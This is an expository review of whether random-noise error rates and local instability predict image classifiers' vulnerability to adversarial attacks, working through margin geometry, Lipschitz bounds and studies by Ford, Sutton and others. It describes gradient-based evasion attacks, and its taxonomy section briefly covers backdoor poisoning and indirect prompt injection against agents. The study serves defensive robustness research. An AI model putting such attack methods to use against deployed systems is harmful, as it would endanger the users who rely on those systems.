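# Does local instability in a model's output predict its vulnerability to attack?

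## The question and the terms it needs

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. Most modern ones are neural networks, which are made of layers of units, each layer feeding the next. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and passes the result through a fixed function (Petersen and Zech, 2025, *Mathematical theory of deep learning*). Training sets the weights by minimising the loss, a penalty for wrong answers on a collection of labelled examples. Trained classifiers can do well on ordinary pictures and still fail on adversarial examples, which are pictures that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the model gets them wrong.

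A classifier correctly labels a photograph of a stop sign. A tester makes a thousand copies of the photograph and adds a little random noise to each. The fraction of copies that the classifier mislabels is the noise error rate at that photograph. An attacker starts from the same photograph but looks for one small change, of any kind, that makes the classifier label it "speed limit". The question is whether the noise error rate predicts the attacker's success.

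There is some reason to think that local instability predicts vulnerability to attack, since noise tests and attacks both explore inputs close to the original, and a label that flips often under noise must have a failing input nearby. But a label that holds under noise may still be vulnerable. Even if a thousand noisy copies produce no errors, the true error rate could be about 0.3 per cent, and an attacker needs only one failing change, which random draws may practically never hit.

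The noise error rate is one measure of local instability, meaning how much, or how often, a model's output changes when one input changes slightly. Other measures use the slope of the output, or compare the output for a picture with the output for a cropped copy. All of them are appealing because they are quick to compute. Attacking every new input to see whether it is vulnerable takes too long for a system that must answer in real time, as Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, so a faster warning score would be useful.

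### Boundaries, margins and the size of a change

Think of every possible image as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the image. The classifier divides this space into regions, one or more for each class, and the decision boundary is the set of points at which it switches from one class to another. The input margin of an image is its distance to that boundary, or in other words the size of the smallest change that alters the predicted class. For an image x and a change δ:

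input margin(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which class(x + δ) ≠ class(x)

The input margin at x is the size of the smallest change to x that changes the classifier's label (strictly, the greatest lower bound of such sizes). If the classifier labels x correctly, an attacker limited to changes smaller than the input margin cannot succeed, but one allowed slightly larger changes can, given a good enough search. If the classifier already mislabels x, the attacker doesn't need to change it.

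The double bars stand for size, which can be measured in more than one way. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the general family of measures, two of which matter here. The Euclidean norm squares the change to each number, adds up the squares and takes the square root. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single number. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 numbers, which we can put on a scale from 0 to 1. Shifting every number by 8/255, a common allowance in attack experiments, gives a change with a maximum norm of 0.03 and a Euclidean norm of about 1.7. Switching a single number from 0 to 1 gives a change with a norm of 1 on both measures. The faint overall shift is therefore the smaller change by the maximum norm but the larger by the Euclidean norm, so a claim that an image is "robust" means little unless the norm and the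 size of the change are specified.

Ngnawé and colleagues note that computing the exact input margin of a deep network is intractable in general. Researchers instead bound it from two sides. A successful attack gives an upper bound, because the boundary is no farther away than the altered input, and a mathematical guarantee gives a lower bound.

The logit margin, by contrast, takes one run of the model to compute. Logits are the raw scores that a classifier gives to the classes before it turns them into probabilities, and the logit margin is the gap between the two highest. With logits of 7 for "stop sign", 4 for "speed limit" and 1 for "yield", the logit margin is 3 and the probability of "stop sign" is about 95 per cent. (Some papers subtract the best wrong score from the score of the true class, which gives the same number when the prediction is correct and a negative one when it is not.)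 Because the logit margin is measured in scores, its relation to the pixel change an attacker needs depends on how fast the scores change as the pixels change.

### How fast the output can change

The local Lipschitz constant measures that speed. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, define it over a ball of radius ε around the image x:

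L(x, ε) = the largest value of ‖f(a) − f(b)‖ / ‖a − b‖ over all pairs of different points a, b in the ball

Here f is the list of logits. The local Lipschitz constant is the largest change in output per unit change in input within a small region. For a smooth function that outputs a single number, it equals the steepest slope in the region.

Speed and logit margin together give a guarantee. Suppose the logit margin is 3 and can shrink by at most 6 for each unit of change in the input. Then a change smaller than 3/6 = 0.5 cannot close the gap, so the class cannot flip. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) credits Tsuzuku and colleagues with the formal version, in which the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant gives a radius within which the point is provably safe. The bound on speed has to hold throughout that radius.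 If it holds only within 0.2 of the image, the guarantee extends only that far.

Slow change and a wide gap together prove that a model is safe, but a model whose scores change fast can also be safe. For example, a classifier might take a single number x as input and give its two classes the logits 10 + sin(1000x) and 0. The first logit has slopes of up to 1,000, but the gap between the two never falls below 9, so the predicted class never changes and no adversarial example exists.

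Asante and colleagues prove that a classifier can have an arbitrarily large logit margin and an arbitrarily small loss at a point where its local Lipschitz constant is arbitrarily high. Confidence at a point therefore places no limit on instability around it, which is a sound reason to look at the neighbourhood as well as the point. The theorem shows that such classifiers exist, but not how often trained networks behave like this. It also does not imply that there is an adversarial example near the point. The oscillating classifier meets the theorem's conditions if the 10 and the 1,000 are raised as needed, yet it has no adversarial examples.

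Sampling can also underestimate local instability. Asante and colleagues score an image by altering it once and dividing the change in logits by the change in pixels. They prove that this score cannot exceed the local Lipschitz constant, provided the altered copy lies inside the region the constant covers. A high score is therefore good evidence that the logits change steeply near the image, but a low score may only mean that the sample missed the steep part.

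### Searching for the change, and training against it

A gradient-based attack computes the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the model's loss fastest, then moves the image a small step that way. Projected gradient descent, a standard method described in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), repeats this step many times and adjusts the image whenever the total change exceeds the allowed limit, bringing it back within that limit.

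This kind of search needs access to the inside of the model, but attackers can also work from the final labels alone. When a search fails, the point may be safe or the search may have been poor. Past results give reason to suspect the search. Vassilev and colleagues report that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented 13 published defences by tailoring attacks to each one. In most experiments, then, a "safe" point is one that a particular attack failed to break.

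Adversarial training uses the same search to defend the model. At each step, the developer attacks the current model on a batch of training images, then trains it on the attacked versions with their correct labels. This works better than most defences, but running an attack at every step makes training slow, and the model usually loses some accuracy on unaltered images.

A model overfits when it fits its training data more closely than it predicts new data, for example when it classifies 100 per cent of its training images correctly but only 80 per cent of new ones. Overfitting describes the model as a whole, whereas instability, as used here, is defined for each input separately. Whether overfitting causes instability is an empirical question.

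### What "predicts" can mean

Papers on this subject use "predict" for at least three different achievements, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

A score may rank the images given to a single model, so that those with higher scores tend to fall to smaller attacks. Researchers usually report this as a rank correlation. Kendall's version is the share of image pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The other common measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a score ranks a random vulnerable image above a random safe one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC is undefined if every image falls to the attack, as can happen with an undefended model, because there are no safe images to compare with.

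Declaring a particular point safe or unsafe also requires a cut-off, which in practice misclassifies some points. Even an AUROC of 0.9 means that the score wrongly orders one in ten pairs of a vulnerable and a safe point, and the errors may include the very images an attacker would pick. Ngnawé and colleagues therefore also report how many safe points a score wrongly flags when its cut-off catches 95 per cent of the vulnerable ones. They prove that the logit margin has a perfect cut-off for every attack size if and only if it orders all points as the input margin does. Real scores do not achieve this ordering perfectly. One adversarial example is enough to show that a point is unsafe, but proving it safe requires a guarantee like the one above, which a correlation cannot provide.

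The third use is to compare whole models and test whether the model with lower average instability also resists more attacks. The usual measure of resistance is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under an attack of a given size. Ngnawé and colleagues stress that robust accuracy describes the model as a whole and can't be used to judge a single instance.

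Scores that rank images within a model can mislead when used to compare models. Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by ten makes every logit margin and every local Lipschitz constant ten times larger, but the highest logit is still the highest, so the decision boundary does not move and no attack becomes easier or harder. Each score ranks the images in the same order in both models. However, the larger logit margins make the scaled model look far safer than the original, and the larger Lipschitz constants make it look far more fragile, though the two are identical as classifiers. The ratio of logit margin to Lipschitz constant, which the guarantee uses, does not change.

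### Which attacks the question covers

Changing an input is only one way to attack a model. On 9 November 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a new draft of its taxonomy of attacks, open for comment until 18 December. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and four co-authors, 2026) classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the model's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Its keywords include evasion, data poisoning and privacy breaches. The draft uses "SI", for super intelligence, where most people write AI. A recent executive order directs federal agencies to do so, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The draft builds on the 2025 edition by Vassilev and colleagues, which is the source for the descriptions of attacks in the table below. The last column applies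 them to the present question.

| Attack | Stage | What the attacker does | Does a point near a boundary matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | After deployment | Alters an input so that the model misclassifies it | Yes, when the alteration has to be small |
| Availability poisoning | Training | Corrupts the training until the whole model works badly | No, the target is overall performance |
| Targeted poisoning | Training | Plants data that change the prediction for a few chosen inputs | Indirectly: the boundary moves and the input stays put |
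| Backdoor poisoning | Training and deployment | Trains in a hidden reaction to a trigger, then puts the trigger into an input | Not necessarily, since the trigger may move the input a long way |
| Membership inference | After deployment | Queries the model to learn whether a record was in the training data | Only as a possible clue |
| Other privacy attacks | After deployment | Reconstructs training data, infers facts about them as a whole, or copies the model | No, a boundary near one input is not the target |

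Only evasion directly resembles the stop sign example, and even that resemblance is rough. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study by Apruzzese and colleagues, who found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than run gradient searches. Such changes can be large by either norm even when a human reader barely notices them. Text raises a related problem because words have no brightness to adjust slightly, so an attacker has to preserve the meaning instead.

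NIST (2026) announced that the new draft concentrates on agentic systems and adds a separate index of attacks on them. An agent is a program that takes its own actions, such as browsing the web, towards a goal someone has set. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. Measures of local instability test slight changes to an input, so they reveal little about an attack that adds whole sentences of new instructions.

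Some attacks do not involve the model's behaviour, such as stealing a password or exploiting a flaw in the server that runs the model. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the surrounding platform to the ordinary taxonomies of cybersecurity. Output stability does not measure vulnerability to them, since a classifier with a wide margin around every image can still run on an insecure server.

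## Errors under random noise and the distance to the nearest adversarial example

Image classifiers make mistakes on noisy images and on images with tiny changes chosen to fool them. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) made the strongest case that these two failures are the same weakness. They argued that a classifier's adversarial examples are about as close to the original images as its error rate under noise would lead us to expect.

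They worked mainly with Gaussian noise, which adds a separate random draw from a bell curve centred on zero to every number in the image. The standard deviation σ measures the curve's width, and μ is the noise error rate. They assume that noise never changes the correct label.

### The flat-boundary formula

Suppose that the decision boundary near a correctly classified image is flat, and that everything beyond it is an error. Only movement straight towards the boundary then matters, because movement parallel to it never changes the label. Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction, so its component towards the boundary is a single draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A noisy copy becomes an error when that draw exceeds the distance to the boundary:

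μ = Φ(−distance/σ)

Here Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. Turning the equation round gives

distance = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

This distance is the Euclidean input margin. If the error rate under noise is 1 per cent at σ = 0.1, the boundary is 0.23 away, because one draw in a hundred exceeds 2.33 standard deviations. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, has 3,072 numbers, and the noise changes all of them, so a noisy copy typically lies σ√3072, or 5.54, from the original. A few failures at that distance therefore imply an error more than 20 times closer. In three dimensions the effect would vanish, because a typical noisy point would lie only 0.17 from the original, nearer than the boundary.

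The formula also implies that the margin grows slowly as noise errors become rarer. The boundary is 2.33σ away at an error rate of one in a hundred and 4.75σ away at one in a million, so cutting noise errors ten-thousandfold only roughly doubles the margin. Ford and colleagues calculate that even with noise as heavy as σ = 0.6, the nearest error could be more than 5 away only if the noise error rate were below 10⁻¹⁵, which is too low to measure by sampling.

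### How flat is flat enough?

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, calculated how far an input must move in a random direction before its label changes. In d dimensions, a random direction runs mostly parallel to the boundary, and only about 1/√d of each step goes towards it. The random noise needed to change the label therefore grows as √d times the input margin. An attacker can succeed with a change that would be too small to alter the label in a random direction. The factor √d is 55 for CIFAR-10 and about 400 for the larger photographs in their experiments.

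Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, had already proved the √d result for linear classifiers, whose boundaries are flat. The 2016 theorem extends it to boundaries that curve very little. A rough calculation shows why the curvature must be small. Noise has to travel √d margins to reach the boundary. Over that distance, a boundary with radius of curvature R bends away from a flat one by about d × margin²/(2R). For the flat approximation to hold, this deviation must be small compared with the margin, so R must be large compared with d margins. The theorem requires a radius of at least 5d margins, which is more than 15,000 margins for a CIFAR-10 image.

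Fawzi and colleagues found this curvature too difficult to estimate in high dimensions, so they drew two-dimensional sections instead. The boundaries looked nearly straight except where two boundaries met. They also tested the prediction that an attacker who can search only a random subspace of m dimensions should have to move √(d/m) times the full margin. With subspaces of one hundredth of the input's dimensions, the measured distance averaged 1.10 times the prediction for a small CIFAR-10 network and 1.04 times for VGG-19, a large network of the time for ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs usually sorted into 1,000 classes. The agreement is impressive, but it applies to an attacker with at least a few dozen directions to choose from. For a single random direction, the theorem's upper and lower bounds are much farther apart.

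### The test on trained networks

If boundaries were flat, the distance to the nearest error would be 2.33 times the noise level that produces 1 per cent errors. Ford and colleagues measured both quantities for test images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using sampling to find the noise level and projected gradient descent to find the nearest error. They tested networks with ordinary training, networks trained on noisy images and, for CIFAR-10 only, an adversarially trained network.

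They plotted medians for groups of 50 images, and most groups fell close to the predicted line. This is good evidence that margins are about as large as noise errors suggest, but weaker evidence about any single image, because a median over 50 images hides most of the scatter. The attack also gives only an upper bound on the distance, and the search stopped at 1, so the plot cannot show larger margins.

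The formula fits the individual cases they illustrate less closely. For one CIFAR-10 image it predicted an error at a distance of 0.081, and the attack found one at 0.159. (The printed numbers do not quite agree, because the stated noise error rate of 0.21 per cent at σ = 0.04 gives a prediction of 0.115, and a prediction of 0.081 would need a rate of 2.1 per cent.) For an ImageNet photograph of a panda, the formula predicted 0.246 and the attack found an error at 0.189.

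An untargeted attack, which can aim for any wrong class, then found an error on the same panda at a distance of 0.024, a tenth of the predicted distance. The prediction had counted only the noisy copies that the network labelled "miniature poodle", but the closer error was "indri", a kind of lemur. A flat boundary at 0.024 would put 38 per cent of the noisy copies on the wrong side at that noise level. Either the network labelled many of the copies "indri", or the boundary there was far from flat. Either way, counting one kind of error gave a poor estimate of the distance to the nearest error.

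### Why the training method matters

On average, training on noisy images and adversarial training each increased both the tolerable noise level and the distance to the nearest error. Noise training had the larger effect on the noise level, and adversarial training had the larger effect on the distance. The adversarially trained network was farthest from the flat-boundary line, with errors farther away than its performance under noise implied.

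The likely reason is that the two methods penalise different mistakes. Noise training lowers the average loss over random points, most of them far from the image. An error region that comes close to the image but contains few of those points adds almost nothing to that average. Adversarial training searches for such regions and moves them away from the image, whether or not random noise would land there.

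A noise test and an attack can rank two models differently. For example, a noise-trained model could reach 1 per cent errors at σ = 0.25 and have its nearest error at 0.4, while an adversarially trained model reaches 1 per cent at σ = 0.2 and has its nearest error at 0.7. The first model does better on the noise test even though its nearest error is closer. Within each model, images that tolerate more noise may still tend to have wider margins. But the formula ranks models correctly only if their boundaries depart from flatness in the same way, and there is no reason to expect that when the models were trained by different methods.

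### What holds without a flat boundary

The same expression appears in a theorem that makes no assumption about the classifier. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality concerns any region of space that contains a share μ of the noisy copies, where μ is below one half. If ε is the median distance from a noisy copy to that region, then

ε ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

with equality when the region is everything beyond a flat boundary. Of all error regions with a given noise error rate, this one keeps the noisy copies farthest away. So if 1 per cent of copies fail at σ = 0.1, half of all the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, however strange the network.

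Ford and colleagues checked how close real networks come to this limit. They made 1,000 noisy copies of each image, attacked every copy and recorded the median distance to an error. All five networks came close to the limit. Adversarial training increased the distances on CIFAR-10, mainly because it reduced the error rate under noise.

The theorem bounds the distance from noisy images to the nearest error, not the distance from the clean image. At σ = 0.1, a typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away from the clean one, so their surroundings may be quite different. For example, a classifier could be right everywhere within 5.7 of the clean image and wrong everywhere beyond. About 1 per cent of the noisy copies would then land outside that ball, and a typical copy would be about 0.16 from an error, within the theorem's limit of 0.23. Yet the clean image would be 5.7 from the nearest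 error, nearly 25 times the distance a flat boundary would give. A very thin error region could also reach almost to the clean image while adding practically nothing to the noise error rate. Without some assumption about the boundary's shape, a 1 per cent error rate at this noise level proves only that an error exists within about 5.7 of the clean image.

The paper contains a theorem about noisy images and a measurement on clean ones. It concludes that models will not be robust in the worst case until they are perfectly robust on average. That conclusion goes further than either result, unless "robust" covers attacks that start from noisy images.

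Randomized smoothing turns the noise error rate into a guarantee for the clean image by building a new classifier, which gives each image the label the original classifier returns most often across noisy copies. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) credits Cohen and colleagues with a formula for the radius within which the new classifier's label cannot change. In its simplest form, the radius is again −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where μ is here the share of copies outside the winning class. If that share is 1 per cent at σ = 0.1, the guaranteed radius is 0.23. The guarantee does not apply to the original classifier.

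### Two concentric spheres

The gap between noisy and clean images disappears if the data themselves are spread evenly in all directions. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) built such a dataset from points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on.

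They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points and tested it on 20 million more, and it made no errors. They then ran an attack that could move a point only along its own sphere, so that the correct label never changed. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from its starting points on the inner sphere. This is very close for this space, where the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

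An isoperimetric inequality explains the result. For any classifier on this dataset, the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error is at most about −Φ⁻¹(error rate)/√n, where n is the number of dimensions. This resembles the noise formula because each coordinate of a random point on the sphere behaves much like Gaussian noise with σ = 1/√n. At an error rate of one in ten million, the bound is about 0.23, so an average distance of 0.18 does not indicate a badly shaped boundary. Networks of three designs all came close to the bound whenever their error rates were high enough to measure.

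Some networks had no adversarial examples. A simple design that squares its inputs had none when it learned a perfect boundary from unlimited training data. When Gilmer and colleagues trained the same design on a million points, it did have adversarial examples, even though its estimated error rate was only about 10⁻²⁰.

A model's error rate constrains the distance to its errors less on real images than on the sphere. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1 per cent of the data and lies an average of 6.59 from the images. A network they trained got only 0.7 per cent wrong, yet its errors were an average of 1.3 away, so its ordinary error rate did not force them to be that close. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the sphere bound probably does not explain practical adversarial examples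 by itself, since real data may lie nearer to a structured surface than to a uniform sphere.

### Noise as a check on defences

Ford and colleagues also proposed using noise to test defences against adversarial examples. Other researchers had shown that several published ImageNet defences only hid the gradients that attacks follow, without removing the errors. These defences compressed the image, reduced its colour depth, moved pixels about, or resized it at random. Ford and colleagues tested them on images with Gaussian noise and found that none brought any improvement. A defence that pushes back a nearly flat boundary should also reduce errors under noise, so one that doesn't is suspect. A noise test also takes far less work than a well-designed attack.

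The check can also reject a defence that works. On MNIST, a well-known adversarially trained network resisted small changes to each pixel but was less accurate than an ordinary network under Gaussian noise, at 78.2 per cent against 96.9 for σ = 0.3. With pepper noise, accuracy fell from 81.4 per cent to 27.5. The network had apparently learned to round each pixel towards black or white, which removes small changes completely but makes the boundary far from flat.

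Noise results can also depend on details that look irrelevant, such as how the images are saved. One ImageNet network trained on noisy images scored 57 per cent on heavily noisy pictures when Ford and colleagues added the noise in memory, but 10 per cent on the published versions of those pictures, which were saved as compressed JPEG files.

### Newer measurements

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured how flat boundaries are. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they found the nearest boundary point, then the nearest one at right angles to the first, and so on for dozens of directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly. This is evidence, at least for these networks, against the existence of needle-thin error regions that would make noise tests useless. The boundaries curved more strongly within the directions an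 attack finds than within random ones, and adversarial training made them flatter and farther from the images.

That last result seems to clash with the 2019 plot, in which the adversarially trained network fitted the flat-boundary line worst. The two may be compatible, because adversarial training also usually increased the number of different classes close to an image. Several flat pieces of boundary at similar distances produce more noise errors than one piece. If five pieces together produce a 1 per cent error rate, each contributes about 0.2 per cent and is 2.88σ away, whereas a single piece with the same total would be 2.33σ away. The network's errors would then be farther away than the one-boundary formula predicts, as Ford and colleagues observed.

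Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made the largest direct comparison of noise errors and attacks in *PRBench*, training 229 models on seven datasets. The table gives some of their results for ResNet-18, a type of network, on CIFAR-10. The noise shifts each pixel by a random amount up to the stated limit, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The noise error rate counts only images that the model gets right without noise.

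| Training | Accuracy without noise | Noise error rate, limit 0.03 | Noise error rate, limit 0.1 | Accuracy under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 2.4% | 38.4% | 0% |
| On random noise | 94.2% | 0.9% | 17.7% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 0.4% | 3.4% | 46.3% |

Training with noise more than halved the errors under noise but did not improve robustness to attack. Adversarial training improved both, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that making a model robust to attack generally also makes it robust to noise, but not the other way round.

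A score of zero in the table does not rule out improvement. The common limit of 8/255 per number allows a Euclidean change of about 1.7, some seven times the margin in the worked example above. A model that moved its nearest errors from a distance of 0.2 to 0.5 would have improved a good deal and could still score zero. The table therefore does not contradict the finding of Ford and colleagues that noise training helps moderately against attacks, but it does show that the help is too small to matter at the attack sizes people usually test.

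Models trained on attacked images all score well above zero, so the floor does not affect comparisons among them. *PRBench* includes seven such methods for this network and dataset, with noise error rates at the 0.1 limit of 3.0 to 4.8 per cent. In 16 of the 21 possible pairs, the model with more noise errors did better under the strongest attack, the opposite of what we would expect if noise errors predicted vulnerability. The differences are small and come from a single network type, so the reversal may not hold elsewhere. Still, the noise error rate would have been a poor way to choose among these seven models. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) describes a method that deliberately makes a similar trade, improving resistance to random changes but giving slightly lower accuracy under attack than standard adversarial training.

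Other recent studies use corruptions, which include blur, fog, altered contrast and compression as well as noise. The 2019 results already gave reason to doubt that these would all behave like Gaussian noise. Adversarial training helped against noise and most blurring, but under the most severe loss of contrast it cut CIFAR-10 accuracy from 85.7 to 55.3 per cent. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports another case in which robustness to corruption and resistance to attack did not change together, in vision transformers, a newer type of network. As the researchers narrowed an internal layer, accuracy on corrupted images fell from 77.2 to 50.2 per cent, while resistance to attack stayed low throughout. Resistance was again too low to fall much further, so the experiment cannot show whether the two would move together in a more robust model.

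In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) tested a much wider range of models: 326 ImageNet classifiers, some of them adversarially trained. They gave each model a corruption score and an attack score by dividing its accuracy on corrupted or attacked images by its accuracy on clean ones. They found no statistically significant rank correlation between the two scores. In 11 matched pairs, adversarial training raised the attack score from 0.12 to 0.52, while the corruption score fell from 0.66 to 0.62. The scores diverged even more under a set of modern training recipes, the longest of which raised the attack score from 0.12 to 0.47 and cut the corruption score from 0.50 to 0.06. Hesse and colleagues suggest that such training moves the boundary away from the images but fits the model too closely to clean images. These results rule out using a general corruption benchmark as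 a stand-in for an attack. They do not refute the formula for Gaussian noise, because the corruption score mixes many kinds of damage.

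## Image classifiers that withstand random noise and fail under attack

Ford and colleagues took errors under noise as a sign that an attacker would find errors close by. But a classifier that makes almost no errors under noise can still be fooled by a tiny, deliberate change. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found this on four image datasets in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, and concluded that random noise is an inefficient way to look for adversarial examples. Both papers start by assuming the same flat boundary. They reach such different conclusions mainly because they used very different amounts of noise.

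### Why random noise misses a nearby boundary

Take an image at distance ε from a flat boundary, in a space of n dimensions. Draw noisy copies evenly from a ball of radius δ around the image, with δ at least as large as ε. By Theorem 1 of the paper, the share of copies that land on the wrong side is at most

½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

The bound follows from comparing volumes. The copies on the wrong side of the boundary fill a cap of the ball. This cap fits inside half of a smaller ball, which has radius √(δ² − ε²) and is centred on the boundary point nearest the image. A ball's volume is proportional to the nth power of its radius, so the cap takes up at most ½(√(δ² − ε²)/δ)ⁿ of the original ball.

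If the noise radius is five times the distance to the boundary, the smaller ball's radius is only 2 per cent shorter than the original's. In three dimensions, the half-ball would still take up 47 per cent of the original volume. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, it would take up only about 3 × 10⁻²⁸ of that volume, because volume is proportional to the radius raised to the number of dimensions.

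In *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin attribute the effect to the geometry behind Fawzi and colleagues' √d result. They conclude that testing an AI system against purely random changes is not enough.

### The experiment

Sutton and colleagues split three image collections into two-class problems, such as telling aeroplanes from cats, and trained a separate small network on each. The collections were CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and a set of German traffic signs. For ImageNet, they used two pretrained networks, ResNet50 and VGG19, and 20,480 photographs.

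Their attack computed the gradient of the loss once, at the original image, and tried 256 step lengths in that direction, up to a Euclidean length of 5. For each image where the attack succeeded, they recorded the shortest step that worked. They then drew 2,000 random changes from a ball whose radius was 1, 2, 5 or 10 times that length, and counted the image as exposed if at least one changed its label.

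The table gives the results for test images. For the first three collections, each figure is the median over a set of two-class problems.

| | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | Traffic signs | ImageNet, ResNet50 | ImageNet, VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers per image | 3,072 | 784 | 2,700 | 150,528 | 150,528 |
| Accuracy | 95.80% | 99.4% | 98.51% | 70.8% | 66.52% |
| Attackable images | 89.96% | 53.01% | 77.00% | 94.2% | 97.07% |
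| Exposed by noise at 2 times the attack size | 0.17% | 0.09% | 0.36% | almost none | almost none |
| Exposed at 5 times | 2.57% | 13.35% | 5.1% | almost none | almost none |
| Exposed at 10 times | 40.57% | 57.43% | 36.07% | 2.5% | 1.4% |

About 90 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images were vulnerable to attack, yet random noise twice the attack's size caused errors on fewer than one in 500 of them. At ten times the attack's size, the figure was 40.57 per cent, but this overstates the networks' fragility under noise, because an image counted if a network misclassified even one of its 2,000 noisy copies. The network misclassified 4 of the 2,000 copies of one aeroplane picture and 83 of those of one cat picture. It correctly labelled a copy of the cat picture in which noise had shifted one pixel value by 1.83, on a scale from 0 to 1.

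The share of attackable images is a lower limit because the attack only tried steps along one line for each image. A search that recomputed the gradient after each step might well have made the classifier fail on images that this attack did not.

Training images were about as vulnerable as test images. On CIFAR-10 the attack succeeded on 91.88 per cent of training images and 89.96 per cent of test images, and noise at ten times the attack size exposed 41.19 and 40.57 per cent of these. The networks labelled 99.7 per cent of their training images correctly, so learning the right label for an image did not keep the decision boundary away from it. A difference appeared only with noise at twice the attack size, which exposed 0.02 per cent of training images and 0.17 per cent of test images, or a few images per problem. These may be test images that happened to fall almost on the boundary. Training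 would have moved the boundary away from a training image that close.

### How the result fits the flat-boundary formula

In high dimensions, nearly all the points of a ball lie close to its surface. Noise drawn from a ball of radius δ therefore behaves much like Gaussian noise with σ = δ/√n, as it does on the concentric spheres, and the formula for the distance to a flat boundary, −σΦ⁻¹(μ), applies to both. By this formula, the noise error rate μ is 1 per cent when the noise radius is √n/2.33 times the distance to the boundary, or 24 times for a CIFAR-10 image.

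Ford and colleagues worked at this noise level, but Sutton and colleagues stopped at a ratio of 10. The next table shows how much this difference matters for an image with 3,072 numbers.

| Noise radius ÷ distance to the boundary | Highest possible noise error rate | Highest chance that 2,000 draws expose the image | Share actually exposed at that multiple of the attack size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁹³ | practically 0 | 0.17% |
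| 5 | 3 × 10⁻²⁸ | practically 0 | 2.57% |
| 10 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.02% | 40.57% |
| 24 | 0.035 | no useful limit | not tested |

Testing with noise reveals almost nothing at a ratio of 10 but regularly produces errors at 24. With 2,000 draws, the chance of seeing at least one error reaches one half at a ratio of about 16. Both papers can therefore be right. If 1 per cent of very noisy copies fail, an error probably lies much closer to the image than the copies do. Even if none of 2,000 mildly noisy copies fail, an attacker may still succeed with a change only a fifth as large as that noise.

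Larger images require even heavier noise. For the ImageNet networks, which take 150,528 numbers per image, noise must be 167 times the attack's size to produce 1 per cent errors. Noise only ten times the attack's size revealed little of these networks' vulnerability, though it should have revealed none.

A tester doesn't know the distance to the boundary in advance, so a pass at one fixed noise level is hard to interpret. It makes more sense to raise the noise until errors appear and then apply the formula, as Ford and colleagues did.

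### Why noise exposed more images than the theorem allows

The values in the table's last column are far above the limits beside them. At ten times the attack size, 2,000 draws should expose at most 0.02 per cent of the images, but they exposed about 2,000 times that share. Either the recorded attacks were longer than the true distance to the boundary, or the boundaries were not flat.

One possible explanation is that the attacks were longer than necessary, because the gradient at the image need not point to the nearest part of the boundary. The two illustrated pictures allow a rough check. The cat failed on 83 of 2,000 copies at a noise length of 19.41. For that failure rate, the flat-boundary formula gives a distance of 0.61 to the boundary. The recorded attack had a length of 1.94, more than three times that distance. For the aeroplane, with 4 failures at a noise length of 3.92, the formula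 gives 0.20, and the attack had a length of 0.39. Four failures is a small count, but changing it slightly has little effect on the estimate. One failure would have given 0.23, and ten would have given 0.18.

The same reasoning applies to the whole collection. Flat boundaries can explain the 40.57 per cent only if about four attacks in ten were at least 1.6 times as long as necessary, and the 2.57 per cent at five times the attack size only if about one in 40 was at least 3.3 times as long as necessary. Neither would be surprising for a search along a single line. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, though, one attack in 40 would have to be more than 11 times as long as necessary, which is harder to believe.

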